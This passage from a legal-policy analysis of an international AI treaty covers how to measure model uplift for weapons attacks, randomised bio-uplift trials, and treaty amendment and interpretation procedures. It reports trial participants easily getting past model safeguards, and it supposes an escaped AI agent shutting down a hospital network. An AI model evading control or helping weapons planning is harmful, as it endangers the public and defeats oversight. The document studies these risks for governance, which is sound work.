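The calculation also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If easier planning doubled the number of groups that tried, from 1,000 to 2,000, there would be 60 successes instead of 10, and five sixths of them would be attributable to the model. A trial that assigns people a task can't measure how many would have tried it without being asked.

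### Which models count as already available

Any figure for uplift, or how much a model helps an attacker, depends on what the attacker is assumed to have without the model, which could be just an internet connection or every other AI model on the market.

Suppose an attacker with only the internet has a 1% chance of success. Five companies then release models in turn, and each model raises that chance by a quarter over the one before, to 1.25%, 1.56%, 1.95%, 2.44% and finally 3.05%. The chance has roughly tripled, but each company can truthfully say that its own model accounts for only a fifth of the successes, compared with what was already available. If the baseline is the internet alone, the fourth and fifth models each more than double the risk.

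The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and concludes that regulators must first set a level of tolerable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also objects to using existing models as the baseline and recommends thresholds with a margin of safety.

SB 53 deals with this problem through the wording of an exclusion. It excludes risks from information that a model outputs if the information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook as the other source, but not a rival's chatbot. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists this exclusion among the changes that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns, so it began as a concession to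 industry. SB 1047 had a looser version, which ruled out only "covered" models as sources. A covered model was, roughly, one that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, so a developer could have cited any smaller chatbot.

California's wording still has two gaps. A foundation model must have broad training data and general uses, so B, the small biology model from the invented cases, may not be one. Any information the public can get from B could then count as already accessible. A chatbot's answer may also count once somebody posts it on a website. A treaty could close both gaps by excluding only information that was public before a fixed date, such as the end of 2022, though it would then also cover information first published in later textbooks.

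The exclusion applies only to information, which matters because the internet already contains a great deal of it. A model that explains from a photograph why an experiment failed gives help that no web page gives in that form.

### The case for comparing with other models

Defenders of open models have a serious argument for the looser baseline. If a new model only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, blocking it imposes a burden and prevents almost no harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends comparing each open release with existing tools and proprietary models. Such a comparison will nearly always be possible, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that open models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

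The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and withdraw the model, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Even according to the framework, a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm may follow, because users can get around a model's safeguards or remove them by fine-tuning.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows how the looser baseline works in practice. Reflection rated the risk from Beam, its first open model, as "Limited", a rating it defines by comparison with similar open models. On one test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts. Under Reflection's method, this result has little effect on the risk rating because four of the other models scored at least 60%.

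Reflection also gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open model. Beam's users averaged 0.4 points and Kimi's averaged 6.6, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The zeros are some evidence for this, but no group worked with only the internet, so the trial can't show what either model adds to a search engine.

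Judging an AI system's contribution by comparison with other available models makes more sense for a single government than for a treaty. California can't stop a Chinese company from releasing a model, so it may reasonably take that model as given. The Parties to a treaty decide together which models become available. If each Party could excuse its own companies by pointing to models from other Parties' companies, the treaty would restrict nobody. This looser baseline is better suited to deciding how to treat a new model when a similar open model has already been released and can't be withdrawn.

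### What the trials found

In a randomised uplift trial, participants are randomly assigned to work with or without an AI model, so any large difference between the groups is probably due to the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

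Four of the 77 people with models completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). But the models seem to have helped with parts of the work. People who had them got further on nearly every intermediate step and did better on four of the five tasks. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Combining all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

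With a ratio of 1.4, about 30% of successes would be attributable to the model, too few to meet a more-likely-than-not test. At the top of the range, the share is 62%, which would meet it. So even this trial can't establish whether the model's contribution meets the test. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, and the low completion rate left the trial too small to rule out a substantial effect.

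*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result with models of about the same age. Its 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the hardest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The design was less strict than the laboratory trial's because ten participants alternated between working with and without models in a set order. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which weakens the argument that closed models are much safer.

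If accuracy were the same as success, a ratio of 4.16 would make about three quarters of successes attributable to the models. Whether mid-2025 models meet the legal test therefore depends on whether one measures the accuracy of answers or success in the laboratory. The laboratory result is more relevant to a treaty, but it is lower than a worst-case estimate would be. Its participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as "worst-case frontier risk". The models in both trials are now about a year and a half old.

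### Trials as evidence under a treaty

A third study is a better template for a treaty because it fixed its criteria in advance. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model at Amazon. They had 527 non-experts write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan.

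Only the radiological plans met this test, and after Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer met it. Yet across the four fields, the specialists rated between 19% (biology) and 69% (chemistry) of the model's instruction as expert-level. SB 53's definition includes "expert-level assistance" with such weapons. Taken alone, that phrase could cover a model that helps its users no more than a search engine would.

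Anyone grading a written attack plan has to guess whether it would work. Rare successes are also hard to measure in trials. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 1% success rate from 3% takes about 770 people in each group, and distinguishing 1% from 1.5% takes about 7,700. The laboratory trial had 153 participants in total, and its results came out six months after it ended. By the time a treaty body had run a trial large enough to resolve a dispute, the developer would probably have replaced the model.

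The Parties could still make more modest use of trials by treating a positive result as enough to require safeguards and a second trial. They could agree on one design, with the internet as the baseline and the pass mark set beforehand. As with any capability test, a negative result shouldn't exempt a model. A state also shouldn't be able to pick whichever published study suits it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions against directly comparing estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work.

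### When the system acts on its own

If an AI system causes a disaster without anyone directing it, there is no attacker for it to have helped. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline in the usual sense. In the formula above, the chance of the disaster without the system is zero, so all of the harm is attributable to the system. SB 53's exclusion for public information doesn't help the developer, because the harm comes from the system's actions rather than from information it gives people.

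Suppose that D, the escaped agent, had shut down a foreign hospital network during its week at large. The developer could still blame the hospital's weak passwords or the customer who gave D its original task. Under the ICJ's approach to concurrent causes, neither would excuse a state that had failed to supervise the developer.

Cases in which several agents act together are harder. If agents from three companies overload a power grid, and any two of them would have been enough, the grid would still have failed if any one of them had not acted. None of them therefore counts as a cause under a but-for test. A treaty could treat all three as causes, as the Minnesota court was prepared to do with the two fires, and let the governments divide the costs afterwards.

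Investigators first have to find out whose AI agents were involved. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions, and any critical harm resulting from them, could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to the model. SB 53 has no such duty. A treaty should probably include one, for instance by requiring agents to carry an identifier and developers to keep logs, and by applying a presumption against a state whose company kept no logs.

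## Changing technical annexes without a new ratification

Some of the numbers in an AI treaty, such as 10^24 FLOP or 16 H100s, will probably be wrong from the start, and the rest will go out of date. The Parties could put them in an annex and agree on a quick way to change it. Treaties on ozone, shipping, pollutants and chemical weapons already work like this. But a quick procedure can commit a state to a limit its parliament never reviewed.

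### Why ordinary amendment is slow

By default, a treaty amendment works like a new treaty. Governments negotiate it, each seeks approval at home, and it binds only the states that accept it. Under the Stockholm Convention, which restricts pollutants that persist for decades, an ordinary amendment takes effect once three quarters of the Parties have accepted it, according to the convention's secretariat. The other Parties stay under the old text until they accept the amendment.

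Suppose an AI treaty with 150 Parties used this rule to lower a training limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. The old limit would stay in force until 113 Parties had accepted the amendment. After that, developers in the other 37 could still train up to the old limit, and foreign companies could rent chips in those countries to do the same.

Amendments to shipping treaties have sometimes taken many years to take effect or have failed to do so. *Conventions*, a guide by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, says that governments adopted six amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea between 1966 and 1973. None got enough acceptances to take effect, so in 1974 governments wrote a new convention that included them. A change to the IMO's own founding treaty, adopted in November 1993, took effect nine years later, according to the United Nations' *Amendments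 to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*. Another, adopted in 1991, took 17 years, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*.

### Ozone: a vote that binds the losers

The Montreal Protocol limits how much of each listed chemical a country may make and use. Under Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the Parties can change those limits by "adjustment":

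1. The secretariat sends the proposal to every Party at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The Parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they can't, two thirds of the Parties voting can adopt it, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The decision binds every Party six months after the UN sends out formal notice, unless the Parties choose another date.

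A Party that votes against an adjustment must either comply with it or leave the protocol, which takes a year's notice. In practice, the Parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, but the possibility of a vote presumably makes holdouts easier to bargain with.

The procedure has worked well. The 1987 text would only have halved the use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned that into a near-total ban in rich countries from 1996. Adjustments usually take effect in about eight months. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records that the Parties adopted a set of changes on December 7, 1995, and that most of them took effect for all Parties on August 5, 1996.

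Under the original voting rule, the two thirds had to represent at least half of the Parties' total consumption of the chemicals. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this requirement with the two majorities. If an AI treaty weighted votes by computing power, the United States could probably block any change alone. Separate majorities of AI powers and other states would spread influence more widely, but if the only AI powers were the United States and China, a majority of that group would require both, so each would have a veto.

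Adjustments, which need no ratification, can't add a chemical to the Montreal Protocol. Article 2(10) requires an amendment for that, which governments must ratify. Governments agreed to add HFCs, a family of refrigerants, in 2016, and the United States ratified the change in 2022. By analogy, the Parties to an AI treaty could lower a limit on training computation by adjustment, but would need an amendment to add a limit on pre-training loss. Adjustments would help them keep up with better algorithms, but not if training computation stopped being a useful measure.

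### Shipping: silence counts as acceptance

After the failures of the 1960s, the IMO switched to "tacit acceptance", under which a change takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object first.

The 1974 safety convention uses this procedure for most of its technical rules. A committee open to all the Parties adopts a change by a two-thirds vote. It counts as accepted after two years, unless the committee chooses a different period of at least one year. The change fails if more than a third of governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. The UK government (2020) reproduces a typical resolution on lifesaving equipment standards, which set July 1, 2012 as the acceptance date. According to the IMO, changes now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

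A government that objects to a change isn't bound by it, even if the change goes through. This does little harm in shipping, because foreign ports can inspect ships and detain unsafe ones. But a model trained in an objecting state doesn't have to pass through a foreign port, so other governments don't get the same chance to inspect it.

### Pollutants: the right to stay out

The Stockholm Convention lets Parties add chemicals to its annexes by consensus or, failing that, a three-quarters vote. A Party that can't accept an addition has one year from the formal notice to opt out. The European Commission (2003) planned for this when it proposed that the European Community join. If the Community hadn't changed its own law within the year, the Commission would have to notify non-acceptance to avoid a breach.

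States can also reverse the default when they join, by declaring that no addition will bind them until they ratify it. Canada did this. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to Annexes A and C of the Stockholm Convention* (2022) lists changes that the Parties adopted between 2011 and 2019, all of which took effect for Canada on August 1, 2022. The Parties had adopted the oldest, a listing of the pesticide endosulfan, 11 years earlier.

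China and India made the same declaration. In 2015 the Parties voted to list a wood preservative over India's objection, and the vote didn't bind India. This is tolerable for a pollutant because each country that stops using it reduces the total. But a limit on AI training would be nearly worthless if either the United States or China opted out.

### Chemical weapons: from Salisbury to the schedules

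The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a slow route and a fast route for changing the treaty in *Article XV Amendments*. On the slow route, a majority of all Parties must vote for an amendment, with none against, and every Party that voted for it must then ratify it. With 193 Parties, that means at least 97 ratifications, and any one of those states could delay the change indefinitely by not ratifying it.

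The fast route is for administrative or technical changes to the annexes. It covers every change to the schedules, the lists that determine what inspectors check:

1. A Party proposes a change, and the Director-General has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, has 90 days to recommend for or against.
3. The recommendation becomes final unless a Party objects within 90 days.
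4. If one does, the full conference of Parties decides at its next session, by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus.
5. An approved change normally binds every Party 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

The Parties first changed the schedules in 2019, when they added the nerve agents known as Novichoks, which Soviet chemists had developed during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew about these agents by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations for fear of exposing their sources and spreading knowledge of the chemicals. A former Soviet chemist later published the structures in a book. The OPCW's scientific advisers looked into the subject in 2011 but couldn't confirm the claims. An AI treaty that listed dangerous training methods would also risk exposing sources and spreading knowledge of the methods.

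On March 4, 2018, an attacker poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. In April, OPCW laboratories confirmed the chemical's identity. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, recounts that Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the schedules that month, and that Russia asked the Director-General to draft a change. But only a Party can formally propose one, and for six months none did. During that time, on June 30, two people in nearby Amesbury came into contact with the same agent in a discarded perfume bottle, and one, Dawn Sturgess, died.

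On October 16, 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1(A) (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). The Director-General's evaluation came out 59 days later. The Executive Council recommended the change on January 14, 2019, 90 days after the proposal. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. If nobody had objected afterwards, the change would have taken effect in about October 2019, a year after the proposal.

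Russia had meanwhile proposed five groups of chemicals. Some overlapped with the Western proposal, and one consisted of carbamates, which the United States had studied as weapons during the Cold War. The Council rejected the Russian proposal in February, mainly because one group didn't seem to meet the criteria for listing. On April 9 Russia objected to the Council's approval of the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to its rejection of the Russian one. Both proposals therefore went to the conference in November.

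Russia offered to merge the texts, but the Western sponsors refused. In September Russia dropped the disputed group, and on November 27 the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. The CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) reports that this took a few seconds and ended in spontaneous applause. No government had to ratify the changes, and the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives June 7, 2020 as the date they took effect for every Party.

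Russia's objection delayed the change by about eight months, but Russia had no veto. If it had kept objecting, the other Parties could have voted, and they were willing to. Two days after agreeing on the schedules, they outvoted Russia and China on the budget by 106 to 19, according to McLeish in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*.

Less than three months after the new schedules took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another nerve agent. Kelle notes that its structure combined features of several newly listed chemicals, but the agent wasn't on any schedule.

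### How these speeds compare with AI

The Novichok change took 27 months from the attack and about 20 from the proposal. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, which is a rough estimate, the computation needed for a given ability falls 19-fold in about 20 months. If the Parties to an AI treaty took that long to lower a limit of 10^24 FLOP, by then developers could do within the limit what would have taken 1.9×10^25 FLOP at the start. With a more modest 2.5-fold gain a year, they could do what would have taken 4.5×10^24 FLOP.

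| Procedure | Does it bind a Party that objects? | Approximate time | How much a fixed FLOP limit loosens meanwhile, at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | yes | at least 12 months, including notice | 6-fold |
| Chemical weapons schedules, nobody objects | nobody objects | 12 months | 6-fold |
| Chemical weapons schedules, Novichoks | yes | 20 months | 19-fold |
| Tacit acceptance in shipping | no | 18 to 24 months | 15- to 36-fold |
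| Stockholm annexes | no | at least 18 months, including notice | 15-fold or more |

Parties to a treaty don't have to wait for a limit to fail before they start to change it. The Parties to the ozone treaty scheduled each cut in production years ahead. The Parties to an AI treaty could likewise adopt limits for the next three years in one decision, so a 12-month procedure for changing limits would matter less. But they would have to forecast progress in AI, and they couldn't correct a bad forecast quickly.

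### Thirty days in the MIRI draft

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body can change the training thresholds, but any member of the Executive Council can veto the change. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so no other Party would have a vote. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can respond fastest if few states have to approve a change.

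An emergency rule also lets the Director-General, who heads the technical body, immediately change the training thresholds, the size at which a chip cluster is covered, or the boundaries of restricted research if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days. After that it needs the Executive Council's approval, and any member can veto it.

If inspectors found that a model trained with 5×10^23 FLOP could design a dangerous virus, the Director-General could lower the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP that afternoon. The United States and China would then have thirty days to agree, or the limit would go back up. At a rate of sixfold a year, methods improve by only about 16% in thirty days, so the rule is fast enough. The deadline also makes both governments decide while the finding is recent, but a lasting change still depends on the two rivals agreeing.

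The wording leaves some gaps. Another clause lets each council member veto the technical body's decisions, with no exception for emergencies. If that veto applies here, one government could cancel an emergency change within the hour. The draft also doesn't prevent the Director-General from reissuing the same order on day 31. The rule covers "changes", which could include raising a limit, perhaps because a country outside the agreement was getting ahead. The draft doesn't specify what happens if the new limit prohibits a training run that inspectors have already approved.

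### The European Commission's threshold

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a similar but slower power over the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the number when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve. The Commission does this by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary law. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. No single country can veto the change. The Commission holds this power for five years at a time, and either body can revoke it.

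Three to six months is faster than under any of the older treaties, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because EU members share a court that can strike down a delegated act and rival powers don't. EU law also restricts delegated acts to the "non-essential elements" of a law. The 10^25 threshold fits that description reasonably well, since it only creates a presumption and the Commission can designate models below it. In a treaty that bans all training above 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would be hard to call non-essential, because it defines nearly all of what the treaty prohibits.

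### What did the states agree to?

All of these procedures face the constitutional objection that a state consents only to the text it ratified. A parliament that ratified a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP didn't vote for one that starts at 10^22, which would affect far more companies.

Defenders can answer that the parliament voted for the procedure as part of the treaty. That is a good answer for small changes, such as the Novichok decision, which affected declarations and inspections. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal. A lower training limit, by contrast, would make new conduct illegal.

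A US federal appeals court considered a related problem in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to stop making and importing methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the Parties agreed on. In later decisions the Parties approved amounts for American farmers and set conditions, including that countries should use existing stocks first. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency for allowing more new production than those conditions permitted.

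The court ruled that the Parties' later decisions were political commitments between governments, not law that American courts could enforce. If they were law, the court reasoned, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body, which would raise serious constitutional questions. The court read the statute in a way that avoided those questions.

The ruling doesn't directly cover adjustments under Article 2(9), which the protocol makes binding. The US Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol as including adjustments, so Congress accepted them in advance. But the court's concern about delegation could still apply to adjustments, and that concern would be stronger for an AI threshold that one international official could change overnight.

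If the Director-General in the MIRI draft made an emergency change lowering the limit, an American company that was still training above the new limit the next day might break no American law. The United States would be in breach of the treaty until it changed its own rules. American agencies normally have to publish a rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, with exceptions for good cause and foreign affairs. On the normal timetable, the emergency change would expire just as the rule took effect. Congress could avoid this by authorising an agency in advance to copy such changes immediately, but it would have to decide how much power to delegate.

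### Limiting the power to change the numbers

Drafters can make that decision easier by putting a range in the treaty itself. The treaty could let the Parties set the training limit anywhere between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP and require ratification for anything outside that range. Each parliament would then know the strictest rule it could face. At sixfold a year, though, Parties that kept lowering the limit to match would reach the bottom of the range in about two and a half years.

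A sunset date makes a change expire unless the Parties renew it, as in the MIRI emergency rule. This prevents a temporary measure from staying in force only because nobody acted to remove it. It also favors any state that prefers the old number, since that state only has to wait.

Another safeguard is to let the fast route change limits in only one direction. If it can only tighten them, a majority can't use it to dismantle the treaty, but legislators worried about sovereignty will like it even less. If it can only loosen them, each parliament consents to the strictest version at the outset, which would fully satisfy the constitutional objection. But improving algorithms will usually call for lower limits, which would still need a new ratification.

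A fixed formula is probably the best answer. The treaty could state that

next year's limit = this year's limit / g,

where g is the measured yearly gain in efficiency, with a maximum of 3. States would ratify the formula, much as legislatures vote once to link pensions to inflation. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, the limit could fall no lower than 3.7×10^22 after three years, and every parliament could work that out before voting. If the true gain were sixfold, the limit would still loosen in effect, but by a factor of 8 over those three years instead of 216.

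Pensions are adjusted using an accepted inflation figure from a statistics office, but estimates of g vary widely, so the Parties would have to agree on the tests and on who runs them. The maximum makes this easier, because once they agreed that the gain was at least threefold, its exact size wouldn't matter.

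## Who decides what the definition covers

A formula can keep a treaty's numbers up to date, but governments will still disagree about what the treaty's words mean. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, restricts research that would "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to develop general-purpose AI systems. If an American university found a way to halve that computation, China might call the reduction dramatic and the United States might not. Whether the treaty covered the research would depend on the rules for interpreting treaties and on who had the power to apply them.

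### How lawyers read a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules. China has joined it. The United States never ratified it but treats most of it as binding custom.

Under Article 31, *General rule of interpretation*, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith and give its words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's "object and purpose". The context includes the preamble and annexes. The interpreter must also consider any later agreement between the Parties about what the treaty means, and how they apply it, if that practice shows they agree on its meaning. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, calls both "authentic means of interpretation".

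Under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter can also consider the negotiating record and the circumstances in which states made the treaty (Villiger 2009, *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*). The interpreter can use these to confirm a meaning, or to find one if Article 31 leaves it "ambiguous or obscure" or leads to an absurd result.

In the university's case, the ordinary meaning of "dramatically" doesn't settle much. Halving the computation is a large reduction, but the whole field achieves it in under five months if efficiency improves sixfold a year. The context would help the university if it had been working on medical scans, because the same article doesn't restrict research on specific applications unless it advances general abilities toward superintelligence. Later practice would also help if both governments had allowed similar papers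 for years. If an early draft had said "tenfold", the negotiating record would favour the United States, unless the negotiators had removed the figure because they thought it too high.

### What a preamble about extinction does

Lawyers on both sides of a dispute over what the definition covers could cite the MIRI draft's preamble, which refers to "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor".

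China's lawyer would argue for a wide reading because, if the treaty exists to prevent human extinction, wrongly restricting a paper does very little harm compared with wrongly permitting one. The American lawyer would reply that the treaty covers only extinction, and that a cheaper way to read X-rays won't cause it. The preamble also refers to preserving access to the benefits of AI.

The wide reading of this clause is probably stronger. The draft restricts early steps toward superintelligence because nobody knows where the danger begins, so it is hard to argue that any step is too early to matter. The narrow reading would be stronger in a dispute over which harms the treaty covers, such as whether "catastrophe" includes mass unemployment. A preamble about extinction therefore tends to keep other subjects out of a treaty while making it cover more of the research that might lead to extinction.

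Drafters can reduce this effect by stating two aims. The preamble to the 1946 whaling convention mentions both conserving whales and developing the whaling industry. When the International Court of Justice (ICJ) interpreted an exception in that convention in 2014, it concluded that the preamble justified neither a restrictive nor an expansive reading.

### Missile defence: a government rereads its own treaty

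In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. They defined a missile defence system as one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In 1983, President Reagan started a research programme that included laser weapons in orbit, which used none of these components.

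Until October 1985, American governments had taken the ban to cover such weapons, because "currently" suggested that the list described only the technology of the day. That month, the Reagan administration announced a different reading. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the definition covered only the kinds of component that existed in 1972. He relied on a side statement in which the two governments had agreed to discuss limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles". If the treaty already banned those systems, he reasoned, there would have been little left to discuss. On this reading, the United States could test a laser in space but couldn't deploy one without an agreement.

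Several of the treaty's American negotiators disagreed, and so did the Soviet Union. The treaty had no judge, and its joint commission could discuss disputes but not rule on them.

The most important resistance came from the Senate, which had approved the treaty in 1972 after officials presented the older reading. Senator Sam Nunn published a long rebuttal of Sofaer's analysis in 1987, and Congress then withheld money for tests that would violate the treaty under the older reading. When the Senate approved another missile treaty in 1988, it added a condition barring presidents from later adopting an interpretation different from the one the Senate had shared. The Clinton administration formally returned to the older reading in 1993.

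A Soviet leader could not have counted on any of this, and China has no legislature that would do the same to its government. It is safer to avoid words like "currently consisting of". The MIRI draft avoids them in its definition of the methods used to create frontier models, which lists examples and then states that new methods may appear.

### Whaling: a court decides

The 1946 whaling convention lets a government permit its citizens to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions the government thinks fit. Japan issued permits for an Antarctic programme that planned to kill about 850 minke whales a year, and the meat went on sale. Australia sued at the International Court of Justice on May 31, 2010, according to the court's summary. Japan replied that each government could decide for itself what counted as research.

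The ICJ disagreed and ruled against Japan on March 31, 2014, by 12 votes to four. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), it declined to define "scientific research" and didn't adopt Australia's four proposed criteria. It focused on the words "for purposes of" and asked whether the programme's design was reasonable given its stated aims. ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* quotes the finding that the work could "broadly be characterized as scientific research" but that the evidence didn't show its design was reasonable. Japan had given little thought to methods that don't kill whales. It had also caught far fewer whales than it said the research needed, without changing its aims.

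This test would be useful for exemptions in an AI treaty, such as the special permission the MIRI draft allows for safety evaluations. A judge wouldn't have to find that a developer was lying about wanting to study safety, only that the study didn't need a model of that size.

Japan stopped the programme. As Payne (2014) noted in *Australia v. Japan*, the ruling didn't prohibit future whaling that met the convention's requirements, and in 2015 Japan started a new Antarctic programme with a quota of 333 minke whales. That year it also stopped accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes about marine life. In 2019 it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The losing state could therefore avoid another ruling even after the court had settled what the convention meant.

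### Incapacitating chemicals: the Parties vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention includes "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" among its permitted purposes. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of powerful sedatives into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and well over 100 hostages died. It remained unclear whether the exception covered such a use, and Switzerland officially raised the question in 2008.

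In December 2021, the Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention decided that the aerosolised use of central nervous system-acting chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes" (OPCW, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, 2021). The OPCW's scientific board had advised that these chemicals, which include fentanyl, differ from riot control agents such as tear gas. Aerosolised central nervous system-acting chemicals can also have a very low safety margin, partly because they spread unevenly and people react to them differently.

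The decision passed by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions (Jakob 2022, in SIPRI's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*). Opponents called it an amendment in disguise. Their procedural objection had some basis, because a single vote against defeats a formal amendment, while this decision needed only two thirds of those voting. Iran and Russia dissociated themselves from the decision.

The decision's legal force is uncertain. Quinn (2021), in *OPCW: 26th Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, quotes a South Korean delegate who said that it created no obligations and only identified a common understanding. In the whaling case, the ICJ refused to treat resolutions as later agreements under Article 31 when some Parties, including Japan, hadn't supported them. Russia could use that argument, but the 85 supporters would find it very hard to defend using such an aerosol themselves.

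The decision was also deliberately limited to aerosols and law enforcement. The Red Cross warned that nobody should conclude from this that other toxic chemicals, or other ways of delivering them, were acceptable. An AI treaty conference that ruled on one kind of model would likewise need to say that its ruling did not make other kinds acceptable.

### Who could decide for AI

| Who decides | Expertise | Neutrality | Speed | Secrecy |
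|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each Party for itself | best on its own models | none | immediate | nothing leaves the country |
| Technical body | high on facts, low on law | depends on who appoints the staff | days or weeks | inspectors see code and data |
| Political council | borrowed from advisers | members protect their own interests | days, or never | members see each other's secrets |
| Court or arbitrators | high on law, low on AI | best available | weeks for an interim order, years for a judgment | hearings are often public, though arbitration can be private |

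Letting each Party decide for itself what the definition covers protects secrets best, but it would make the treaty little more than a promise by each Party to do as it sees fit. In the whaling judgment, the court rejected this approach for a clause that seemed to give governments wide discretion. The approach would be worse for AI, because a rival might not learn that a government had made a doubtful decision.

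A technical body could establish how many operations a run used, or whether a method would also work for general-purpose models, but it has no special competence to decide whether the result is "dramatic". In the 2021 decision on chemicals, scientists described what the chemicals do and governments decided what the treaty meant, which is a sensible division of labour.

A court is the most neutral choice, but the whaling case at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) took 46 months. If training methods improve sixfold a year, they would improve more than 900-fold in that time. The ICJ can issue interim orders within weeks, but only if it appears to have jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and the People's Republic of China has never made such a commitment. Both would therefore have to accept the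 court's jurisdiction in the treaty itself. Even that might not ensure compliance, since China rejected a 2016 arbitration award on the South China Sea.

Arbitrators are still more plausible than they sound. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which started work in 1981, has nine members. Iran and the United States each choose three, and the other three come from other countries. The tribunal has resolved almost 4,000 claims even though the two states have no diplomatic relations. However, a fund of Iranian money was available to pay successful American claimants, an advantage that an AI panel would lack.

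AI agents might eventually do some of the routine work, since they could answer thousands of small questions quickly. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that refuse instructions that would break a chosen treaty, and considers whether they could apply the Vienna rules or would need special rules and arbitrators. But *Large Language Models and International Law* warns that states may try to push their preferred views into the data behind such systems. The United States and China would also each be unlikely to accept a ruling from the other's model.

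### When the accused holds the veto

In the MIRI draft, the final say belongs to the Executive Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. All of the council's "proactive" decisions require consensus.

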